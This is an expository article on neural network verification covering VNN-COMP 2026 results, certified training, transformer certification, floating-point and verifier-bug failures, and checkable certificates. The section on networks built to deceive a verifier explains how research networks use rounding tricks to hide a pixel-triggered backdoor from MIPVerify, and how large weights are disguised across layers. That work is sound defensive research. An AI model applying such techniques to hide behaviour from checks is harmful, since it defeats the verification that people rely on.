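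Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues explain that researchers propose benchmarks, each a set of related problems, and the entrants vote on them. A benchmark joins the main track if at least half of the entrants vote for it, and 24 did in 2026. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 benchmarks.

The proposer sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits in one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, so a benchmark with many problems allows little time for each. The organisers run the tools on rented cloud machines, and each team chooses one of three types that cost the same. Ten tools used a machine with one A10G graphics card, which has 24 GB of memory, and the other three ran without a graphics card. The results therefore show what a verifier can do in minutes on modest hardware.

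The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum for the main track is 2,400. These are the top five tools and the basic entrant SuperSimple:

| Tool | Score | Problems settled (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 (78%) |
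| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 (59%) |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) |

The 94% success rate is not a reliable estimate for a new network. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Teams can also tune their tools for each benchmark, a practice the organisers want to reduce. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, although it made some of them harder by removing problems that plain CROWN could solve.

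### Vibecheck, a verifier written with AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a developer instructs an AI model to write the code instead of writing it by hand.

Most of Vibecheck's methods already existed. It optimises slopes, calls a mixed-integer solver, and passes two kinds of geometric set, zonotopes and star sets, through the network. Its developers describe its branch-and-bound solver, which runs on the graphics card, as "maybe new".

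Bak is also on the team behind nnenum, an older verifier. It settled 1,378 problems in the same contest, less than half of Vibecheck's total. Part of that gap may come from hardware, since nnenum ran without a graphics card. Vibecheck returned no wrong verdicts in the main track, which is good evidence that it works on problems of this kind but not proof that its code is correct.

### What makes a network hard to certify

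The competition networks vary widely in size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | about 17 min |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min |

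The difficulty of certifying a network depends less on its number of parameters than on how many of its neurons are unstable. That number depends on how many inputs vary and by how much. The image generators are large, but their only inputs are a distance and four noise values, so a verifier can split the input box. The VGG16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. A single-pixel change leaves most neurons with narrow ranges, so few are unstable.

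A region small enough to certify may be too small to be useful. One benchmark covers small movements of a robot's camera indoors, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. These are far smaller than the camera's movements in normal use.

Memory also limits which networks can be certified. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard implementations of CROWN keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one graphics card. Bounding 100,000 neurons in terms of 150,528 inputs takes about 15 billion coefficients. Stored in full as 32-bit numbers, they would fill 60 GB, more than twice the memory of the competition's card. Processing the neurons in batches reduces the memory needed but takes longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted α,β-CROWN to spread the data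 over several cards, using techniques used to train large models.

SuperSimple is a cheap first test of a new network because it needs neither a graphics card nor a paid licence. Its developer built it partly to show how much a non-expert can do with simple methods. If its bounds fall just below zero on typical inputs, a tool that also uses branch and bound has a good chance of raising them above zero. If they are far below zero, the user probably needs a smaller input region or a network trained for verification.

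### Training a network so that it can be certified

Ordinary training usually produces networks that are hard to certify. It rewards correct outputs at the training examples, where large positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose a neuron computes 10·a1 − 10·a2, and both inputs equal 0.5 at some example, so the result is 0. If each input can independently vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the result lies in [−2, 2], which is 20 times as wide as each input's interval. After several such layers, interval bounds are too wide to be useful, and CROWN has many unstable neurons to relax. The property to be certified is also often false, because small changes to the input alter the network's answer.

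Certified training includes the bounds in the training loss. For each training image, the program computes a lower bound m on the correct class's margin over each rival, valid across the whole region around the image. It then calculates the loss as if every margin had fallen to its lower bound, so training to reduce this loss raises the bounds.

IBP suits this purpose because it takes little computation, but early in training its intervals are so wide that they give poor guidance. CROWN-IBP, introduced in 2019, therefore mixes two bounds:

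m = (1 − w)·m_IBP + w·m_CROWN

Here m_CROWN comes from CROWN-IBP's single backward pass. Both parts are valid lower bounds, so any mixture with w between 0 and 1 is valid too. Training typically starts at w = 1, which uses only the tighter bound, and moves towards w = 0. The input region also grows gradually from a single point to its full size.

A network whose properties can be proved with intervals alone tends to be less accurate. Newer methods rely on a stronger verifier after training, so they can put less weight on the interval bounds. MTL-IBP, from 2024, uses

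loss = (1 − w)·L_attack + w·L_IBP

L_attack is the loss at the worst input an attack finds, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss. L_IBP is calculated from interval bounds and can overestimate the worst-case loss. When w is small, the network stays more accurate, and branch and bound can often prove properties that interval bounds cannot.

### Certified accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the network is correct and a verifier proves that its answer stays the same for every input in the region around the image. Certified accuracy describes only those test images, so applying it to new images requires a statistical argument.

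Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured both for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. The figures come from the 60,000-problem test of α,β-CROWN described in the last section, which used 10,000 test images per network:

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
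| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Some of the loss in certified accuracy may come from the verifier, because images on which it timed out could still be robust. At ε = 2/255, the share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

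At ε = 8/255, few problems timed out, so a better verifier would barely change the result, and further progress has to come from training. The narrower network misclassifies, or can be made to misclassify, at least 63% of the images. Its standard accuracy is also low compared with that of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained only for accuracy, which can exceed 95%.

Checking the networks takes a lot of computation. The 2,994 checks that timed out at 1,000 seconds each would alone take almost 35 days if run one after another. Kaulen argues that better training has limited practical value if users cannot prove the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

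### Residual networks, object detectors and vision transformers

Residual connections only add values together, so CROWN handles them exactly. The competition's residual networks for CIFAR-100 have 17 or 19 convolutional layers, and the larger one closely follows ResNet-18, a standard design. The α,β-CROWN team trained these networks using CROWN, so they are easier to certify than normally trained networks with the same layout.

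The object-detection benchmark uses a cut-down version of YOLOv2, a detector released in 2016. The main part of the network is replaced with a much smaller one, and the input is reduced to 52 × 52 pixels. The network divides the image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. The property requires at least one box to keep identifying the original object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy this while also reporting objects that are not there.

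The vision transformers have two or three layers, while full-size ones usually have at least 12. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values using the current input, with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation is linear after training because it uses fixed constants. The two networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark excludes images that CROWN certifies easily and images on which an attack succeeds, so the roughly 60% of properties that α,β-CROWN proved on such networks are harder than average.

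### Language models

Transformers are difficult to certify because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It multiplies one token's query by the other tokens' keys to get scores, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the values.

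*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the product of query and key, rather than softmax, makes the exact worst case for attention hard to find. If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary in boxes, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. CROWN bounds each operation separately, so it adds up worst cases that may not occur together. Ataei's method bounds the operations jointly. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, it gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each bound covers one head's contribution when that head's inputs vary slightly, not the model's final output.

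In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certified bounds on how far the output of a GPT-2 layer can differ from that of a simpler substitute network when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Researchers often use such substitutes, whose active neurons correspond to recognisable topics, to interpret a layer. Ladner and Althoff enclosed the possible values at each layer in a convex region and verified that layer alone, because current verifiers do not scale to the full model. The certified difference was large in later layers, and attacks confirmed that much of it was real. Retraining one substitute with bounds in the loss cut the certified difference by about 90%.

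Their tests also suggest that a better verifier would not be enough. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. No sound verifier could prove that synonyms leave the prediction unchanged for those sentences, because that claim is false.

The largest attempt to check a whole language model's output, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), covers all 12 blocks of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It tests whether the most likely next token stays ahead of the other 50,256 when the embeddings change slightly. The method approximates the network by its gradients and multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 produced some false certificates. A factor of 2 produced none in 450 test cases on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, but it reduced the share certified at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. These results are not certified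 bounds in the sense used here, because the safety factor is supported by tests and not by a proof. The embedding changes covered are also tiny, since replacing a word usually moves its embedding much further than 0.002.

Xu and colleagues' 2020 certification of a film-review Transformer is a better example of a sound result for real word changes. But the Transformer only labels reviews as positive or negative, and the result covers at most six synonym replacements per sentence.

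Some researchers change the model to make it easier to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes GPT-2-type models that omit layer normalisation and replace softmax with sparsemax, which sets many attention weights to exactly zero. The NeuralSAT developers are working on ZonoGPT, a bounding method for larger GPT models.

Deployed language models are far larger. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). That is more than 3,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. A deployed model also generates hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before, whereas the GPT-2 check covers a single token.

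For now, a developer can certify a small network that works alongside the language model. The competition's two sentence classifiers are examples. One detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. Each has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and could screen messages before they reach a chatbot. The proof covers only the classifier, not Sentence-BERT, the larger language model that converts each message into numbers.

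## How a "verified" result can be wrong

A verifier sometimes reports that a property holds when the network in use violates it. This can happen when rounding error changes the sign of a margin, the verifier has a bug, or the file it reads describes a different network from the one in use. The theorem behind CROWN still holds in these cases, and the verifier usually gives no warning.

### How rounding changes the sign of a margin

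The theorem assumes real numbers, but the verifier and the network both compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format for networks, keeps about seven, and double precision keeps about 16. The processor rounds each result to a number it can store, so a long sum can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose the last layer computes the margin at some input by adding 100, 0.000003, −100 and −0.000001. The exact sum is 0.000002, so the correct class wins. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 100 are about 0.0000076 apart, so adding 0.000003 to 100 gives 100 again.

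| Order of addition | Running totals | Sign of margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0.000003, −100, −0.000001 | 100, 100, 0, −0.000001 | negative |
| 100, −100, 0.000003, −0.000001 | 100, 0, 0.000003, 0.000002 | positive |

Software libraries order arithmetic operations for speed, and the order can differ between an ordinary processor and a graphics card. If the verifier uses a different order from the network, it can find a positive margin at an input that the network misclassifies.

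### Attacks on trained networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced such failures in small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. They took 32 test images from each dataset that MIPVerify had certified, and treated each image as follows:

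1. Dim the image until MIPVerify only just certifies it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the surrounding region with the smallest margin.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixels, keeping those that lower the margin, until the network misclassifies it.

Running the last step of the attack on five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch gave 320 cases, 82 of which produced a misclassified image. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Because the attack starts from images at the very edge of what MIPVerify accepts, 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary images.

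CROWN did not make these mistakes. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. When the true minimum margin is close to zero, CROWN's looser bound usually falls below zero, which leaves some room for rounding error. Branch and bound removes that room because it keeps raising the bound and stops as soon as the bound is positive in every case.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

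Someone can still design a network on which CROWN fails. Jia and Rinard built one with two class scores, u and 0.0000001, where u is the output of a ReLU. They chose the bias so that the ReLU's largest possible input is zero in exact arithmetic. This means u is always zero and the second class always wins, as CROWN certified. But in all five implementations, rounding error raised u above 0.0000001 for some inputs, which changed the prediction.

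The attack relies on a common shortcut. If a layer's ReLUs are always on, a verifier can merge it with the next layer into a single weighted sum, but the merged layer rounds differently from the original two. Scores as small as 0.0000001 would look suspicious, so the designer can add layers that multiply them by ten million.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding as a switch. One neuron in their network has a maximum value of

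ω + 1 − ω

where ω is a very large number. In exact arithmetic this is 1. In double precision, if ω is above 2^53, adding 1 to it can leave it unchanged, and the result is then 0. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. MIPVerify's solver chooses its own order, and the user cannot easily control it. The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three different solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

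A weight of 2^54 is easy to spot, but spreading it over 20 or 50 layers disguises it, because the typical weight on that path is then only about 6.5 or 2.1. MIPVerify gave wrong results on these disguised networks with all three solvers in more than 92% of trials at ω = 2^54, and in every trial at larger values.

Zombori and colleagues used the switch to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. Raising the top-left pixel above 0.05 made the network output the next digit, turning a 3 into a 4. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so a region with ε = 0.1 always contains a violating input. All the test images were therefore vulnerable or already misclassified, but MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% were, the same as for the original classifier.

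### Protecting a result against rounding

The clearest sign that a "verified" result may be wrong is a certified bound just above zero. Other signs are very large weights, verdicts that change with the hardware or precision, and results of NaN ("not a number"), which a computer returns for an invalid operation.

A simple precaution is to require a minimum margin τ by asking the verifier to prove F(x) − τ > 0. For one sum of n terms in single precision, a standard result puts the rounding error, in any order of addition, at no more than about

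(n − 1) · 2^−24 · (sum of the terms' absolute values)

For the four contributions above, this limit is 3 · 0.00000006 · 200, or about 0.000036, which is 18 times the exact margin. In a deep network, later layers can amplify earlier errors, so the user has to carry the limit through every layer. The resulting τ is often much larger than the real error, so the verifier will fail to prove some true properties. Guessing τ is easier but provides no guarantee, because a network's scores can have any scale. Jia and Rinard make the same objection to verifying a slightly larger ε than the claim needs.

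Running α,β-CROWN in 64-bit arithmetic reduces the verifier's rounding error, but it doubles the memory for each stored number and is much slower on many graphics cards. The higher precision does not change the rounding in the deployed network. Zombori and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond with a network that relies on a rounding error that occurs only in the less precise computation.

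Outward rounding gives a proof instead of a safety allowance. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so each interval still contains the exact value. With the four contributions in their first order, the intervals after the second, third and fourth terms are

- [100, 100.0000076]
- [0, 0.0000076]
- [−0.000001, 0.0000066]

The last interval contains both the exact sum and the sum the network computes. Its lower end is negative, so the verifier does not return "verified". DeepPoly accounts for rounding this way, and PyRAT's developers describe their tool as floating-point sound when it runs on a CPU. Accounting for rounding takes extra computation and makes the bounds slightly looser.

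Even so, outward rounding protects the deployed network only if the verifier covers the order of operations that the network uses. Outward rounding in the second order would give a narrow interval around 0.000002, which contains the exact sum but not the −0.000001 that a network using the first order would compute. Szász and colleagues (2025) argued more generally that a sound bound on a network's exact output may not be sound for the deployed network. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their answer accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites this argument as a reason to make the arithmetic an explicit part of what a verifier checks.

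Anyone giving a floating-point guarantee needs to state which implementations it covers, because moving the network to a Winograd convolution or a 16-bit format can invalidate it. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, since the network would also have to compute exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that does.

Quantised networks can avoid the problem. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every activation is a multiple of another, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. As long as this combined step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error in the sum, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. The drawbacks are that the weights and activations are less precise, and that there is less research on robust training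 and verification for quantised networks than for floating-point ones.

As a defence against the ω attack, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. Test accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the two large weights no longer cancelled exactly. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise it makes the backdoor detectable by the verifier, which found it for 98.3% of test images in one such network. The user has to either verify several altered copies or verify one and deploy that same copy. This defence targets one attack, and other numerical attacks may still work.

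### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier is a large program, and an error in it can make it report a proof when it should have left the problem undecided. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a vision-transformer benchmark. No entrant had found a counterexample to any of them, so no other result contradicted Marabou's. The organisers later found that Marabou's proofs were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

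Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, devised a test for such cases. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else in the region. The training loss has two parts:

- One part rewards a wrong answer at each planted counterexample, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the counterexample easier to find.
- The other part rewards correct answers at the worst inputs that an attack found in the last 300 rounds of training. Using only the latest round left no hidden counterexamples at all.

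They then attacked each planted problem from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, ran a second set of attacks, and discarded every problem where an attack succeeded. This left 206 problems across 26 networks. The property in each of these problems is false, so a verifier that reports any of them as proved is wrong. The full set also includes 260 ordinary problems, so developers cannot assume every property is false.

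The test exposed false proofs by three verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its average. When splitting neurons, each "proved" all ten false properties on two of these networks. When splitting the input box, they "proved" seven and four. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, which both tools use. Its calculation was correct only if the window moved by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different distance. Its developers have fixed the bug.

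The 2023 version of Marabou returned "verified" for 29 false properties of tanh networks and vision transformers. Its developers suspected that the error came from its connection to the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown. Neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou verified any false properties, though the 2024 version no longer supported the vision transformers.

Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between tools with separate code. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA as well.

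Passing SoundnessBench does not show that a verifier is free of bugs. On four of the networks, the researchers deliberately introduced bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that shrank the input region and the intermediate bounds. The benchmark revealed the bugs only when the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%. When they made the tools discard random cases during branch and bound, false proofs appeared only once 38% to 45% of the new cases were discarded. A verifier can also pass because it is too weak to prove anything. PyRAT, for example, proved none of the ordinary problems on the average-pooling networks.

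According to Kaulen and colleagues, every property in the SoundnessBench category of the 2025 competition was false. Tests like these, with known answers, take little time, and users can make them for their own networks. Suppose the lowest value of F that an attack finds in the region is 0.37. The claim "F(x) > 0.38 for every x in the region" is then false. The user switches off the verifier's own attack and gives it this claim. If the verifier answers "holds", it has a fault. The test uses the same layers as the real problem, but it may miss a small error in the bounds.

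The user can also run the network on sampled inputs and check that every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. The verifier ACT does this automatically. A value clearly outside its bounds shows a fault even if the final verdict is right. Using a second, independent verifier requires another full run, and the second tool may not be able to solve the same problems. A certificate provides stronger evidence because a separate checker can use it to confirm the verdict without relying on the verifier.

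### What the competition's error counts measure

Ladner and colleagues publish a table of "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for the main track of the 2026 competition, where CE stands for counterexample. These are the tools it lists, with the number of properties each reported as proved:

| Tool | "Unsat" answers | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1 |
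| CORA | 878 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 2 |
| ACT | 799 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 94 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

An entry in the table may be a false proof or a "violated" verdict with an invalid or missing counterexample. The table does not distinguish the two, so NeuralSAT's 94 entries are not evidence of 94 false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexamples, which probably explains much of Agate's total.

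The table can also omit false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the organisers accept a "violated" answer only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof counts as correct. All 204 of SobolBox's "unsat" answers come from sampling alone, yet the table lists only two errors for it, so a low error count is weak evidence that a tool's method is sound.

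### Proving that a bounding rule is sound

A new bounding rule can be mathematically wrong. For example, a developer deriving an upper line for an unstable ReLU might forget the constant term and write u·z/(u − l) instead of u·(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, the faulty line gives 0.5 at z = 1, where the ReLU is 1, so it is not an upper bound and every proof that depends on it is suspect.

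Experts normally check such rules by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a procedure that automates the check. The developer writes the bounding method in ConstraintFlow, a small language designed for this. ProveSound then applies the method to a symbolic network, which stands for networks of any structure, and reduces the soundness claim to a formula that a general-purpose logic solver can check. For the ReLU rule, the solver would look for any l, u and z with l ≤ z ≤ u for which ReLU(z) falls outside the rule's two lines. If no such values exist, the rule is sound for every network that uses it.

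Someone has to write the method in ConstraintFlow, which is less work than a new hand proof for each method. The result applies to the rule as written there, but it does not show that separate Python or GPU code implements the rule correctly, so this check might not have caught the average-pooling bug.

### When the verified network is not the deployed one

Developers usually train a PyTorch program and then convert it to the ONNX file that the verifier reads. Cordeiro and colleagues stress that the proof is about the ONNX file, and because ONNX has no formal semantics, nothing guarantees that the file matches the original program. For example, the ONNX documentation described convolution in a single sentence with no formula. An ONNX working group is developing a stricter version for safety-related systems.

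Several steps between training and use can change the network's function:

- **Export.** Some exporters run the program once and record its operations. Suppose a program returns x if x ≤ 0.5 and −x otherwise. If the exporter runs it at x = 0.2, the file contains only "return x". A verifier will correctly prove that the file's output is never negative on [0, 1], but the program returns −0.8 at x = 0.8.
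- **Training mode.** If the developer exports the network in training mode, batch normalisation still rescales values using the current group of examples instead of its fixed constants, so the file describes a different function.
- **Preprocessing.** If the application divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network, a change of 1/255 in the image becomes 4/255 at the network's input. A proof for 1/255 at the network's input then covers only a quarter of the intended change.
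- **Quantisation and fine-tuning.** Both alter the weights, so the earlier proof no longer applies.

George and colleagues also list faults in padding, memory layout and attention masks. These faults are hard to notice because the files still load and the shapes still match.

The basic check is to run the original program and the exported file, with the full preprocessing, on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Differences much larger than rounding error reveal a mismatch. The check takes little computation, but it covers only the inputs tried. In the export example, inputs below 0.5 would show no difference. Deploying the exported file itself is safer, because the verifier and the application then at least read the same operations and weights.

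After quantising or fine-tuning a network, the developer can verify the new version from scratch, which takes a full run each time, but it may be easier to reuse the old result. Suppose the verifier has proved that, throughout the region, the old margin is at least m and no class score differs by more than τ between the two networks. The correct class's score can fall by at most τ and a rival's can rise by at most τ, so the new margin is at least m − 2τ. If m = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, the new margin is at least 0.1. This calculation needs a numerical value for m, so an old result that reports only "holds" is not enough.

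TorchLean narrows the gap between the network that is verified and the one that runs by using a single definition for both. Developers must write or import the model in TorchLean's format. The proofs don't cover TorchLean's GPU routines, so anyone who uses those routines has to trust that they are correct.

### Checking a counterexample

Mismatch also affects "violated" verdicts, because a counterexample may fail when run on the real network. Earlier competitions allowed small numerical errors in both the input and the output. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on inputs changes the property being checked. For example, the property f(x) > 0 for x in [0, 1], with f(x) = 1.00005 − x, holds because the minimum is 0.00005. If the judge accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the interval, x = 1.0001 gives −0.00005 and counts as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property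 while another disproved it, and both would receive credit.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. The organisers ignore any outputs in the submitted file and run the input through fixed versions of ONNX and ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX files, on a CPU. The result falls into one of these classes:

- **Correct:** the input and the computed output both satisfy the counterexample file exactly. The tool gets full points, and any tool that answered "unsat" gets a penalty.
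- **Correct with tolerance:** the input is exactly valid, but the output satisfies the file only if the judge allows an error of up to 0.0001. The tool still gets full points, but this result cannot be used against a tool that answered "unsat".
- **Incorrect:** the input lies outside the region, or the output misses by more than 0.0001.

In the example, a tool that submits x = 1 falls into the middle class, because the output is 0.00005 instead of zero or less. A tool that proves the property also scores. The rule avoids penalising either tool for a difference that rounding could have caused, but it does not settle which one is right.

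A single implementation cannot settle whether a borderline counterexample is real, because the rounding error depends on how the sum is computed. With the four contributions from the start of this section, a reference program that adds them in the first order would confirm a counterexample, while one that uses the second order would reject it. Fixing the software version makes the decision repeatable, but another machine may still compute a different sign. Exact arithmetic would show whether the property holds for the ideal network, but the deployed network may behave differently. The user should therefore run a borderline counterexample on the actual hardware and software. If the output violates the requirement, the deployed network has failed, whatever the exact answer is. If it does not, a slightly different input still might, so the user should treat the property as unproved until a verifier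 establishes a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

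## Certificates that a separate program can check

A "violated" verdict comes with an input that anyone can run through the network, but a "holds" verdict usually comes with no evidence, so the user has to trust the verifier. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that such a tool can have more than 20,000 lines of code.

A certificate records enough of the verifier's work for a checker, a separate and much smaller program, to confirm the verdict. The verifier then no longer has to be correct, because a correct checker will reject any faulty certificate that a bug or rounding error produces. The checker itself must still be correct, as must any software it calls and the files that describe the network and the property. Together these form the trusted base, and the four designs below differ mainly in how much it includes.

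### What the checker needs

To re-check a CROWN result, a program needs the network and the property, plus

- the pre-activation bounds l and u of every neuron
- the slope of the lower line for every unstable ReLU
- the split tree, which records how the verifier divided the problem into cases
- the multipliers β that enforce the split conditions in each case

The verifier spends most of its time finding the slopes and multipliers. The checker skips this search and makes one backward pass per case. Any slope from 0 to 1 and any β of at least 0 gives a valid bound, so the check does not depend on how the verifier found these values.

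A wrong pre-activation bound, by contrast, can make a false property look true. In the two-neuron example, the neuron z2 = x1 + x2 − 1 lies in [−2, 2]. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(z2) and a certificate gives 0 as the upper bound on z2. That bound would imply that the ReLU is always off and the output is always 1, but the actual output falls to −1 at x1 = x2 = 1.5. The checker therefore has to confirm the bounds of every layer, not just the last one.

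A certificate that stores a linear bound for every neuron is quick to check, but for a large image classifier the file can be tens of gigabytes. Storing only the slopes makes the file far smaller, but the checker then has to recompute the linear bounds.

The number of cases can also grow exponentially. A counterexample is just a list of input values, but nobody knows how to write a short certificate for every true property. Isac, Barrett and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that a method guaranteed to produce certificates of polynomial size would settle a major open problem by proving that NP = coNP.

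### Replaying the bounds in Lean

TorchLean repeats the bound calculation inside Lean, whose small core, the kernel, checks every proof. The certificate lists interval bounds and linear bounds for each neuron, along with the slopes. Lean works from the input to the output. At each operation, it applies its own bounding rule to the bounds of the earlier values and compares the result with the one in the certificate.

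Take g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + b with b = 0.7, and write s for x1 + x2, so z1 = s and z2 = s − 1. With a slope of 0.5 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, the certificate contains these entries:

| Value | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z1) | 0.5·s | 0.75·s + 0.75 |
| ReLU(z2) | s − 1 | 0.5·s + 0.5 |
| g | 0.2 | 2.45 − 0.25·s |

To check the lower bound on g, Lean takes the lower bound on ReLU(z1), subtracts the upper bound on ReLU(z2) and adds 0.7. The s terms cancel and leave 0.2, so g is positive. If the file gave 0.3 as the bound, Lean would reject it. It would also reject a lower bound on the ReLU with slope 1.2, because the line 1.2·z lies above the ReLU for positive z.

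The certificate can also mark a neuron as on (1), off (−1) or not split (0). TorchLean calls this entry β, although it is not the multiplier used in β-CROWN. Lean treats a marked neuron as linear only if the interval bounds agree with the mark. Over the full input box, z1 lies in [−1, 3], so Lean would reject a certificate that marks it as on. If the verifier restricts the box to x1 ≥ 0.5, z1 lies in [0, 3] and Lean would accept the mark. The format therefore works better for verifiers that split the input box than for those that split neurons. Lean checks the bounds within each case, but the proof does not cover the search that chose the cases.

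George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 robustness problems for an MNIST network, written in the competition's format:

| Where the bounds were computed | Method | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with slopes α | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External program, processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External program, graphics card | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

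The external program proved about twice as many properties as Lean, but George and colleagues do not treat its results as checked until Lean has replayed the exported bounds. Only six properties therefore count as proved in Lean.

Even those six are weaker than an ordinary Lean theorem. Lean computed them in its built-in floating-point numbers, which are fast, but the kernel cannot reason about their values. The results therefore rely on ordinary compiled arithmetic, with the rounding problems described in the last section. TorchLean also has a much slower model of 32-bit arithmetic defined inside Lean, and its developers have proved theorems about how that model rounds. In a separate experiment, one stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in Python.

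In a second test, George and colleagues certified a classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits at ε = 0.02. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean confirmed robustness for 318, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image. The classifier computes a single weighted sum per class and has no activation functions to relax, so the test covers how TorchLean handles certificates but not the lines CROWN uses to bound activation functions.

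The trusted base is Lean, its compiled floating-point arithmetic, and a Python script that converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into Lean's input. The general soundness theorems cover only some of the operations a network may use.

### A list of leaf boxes

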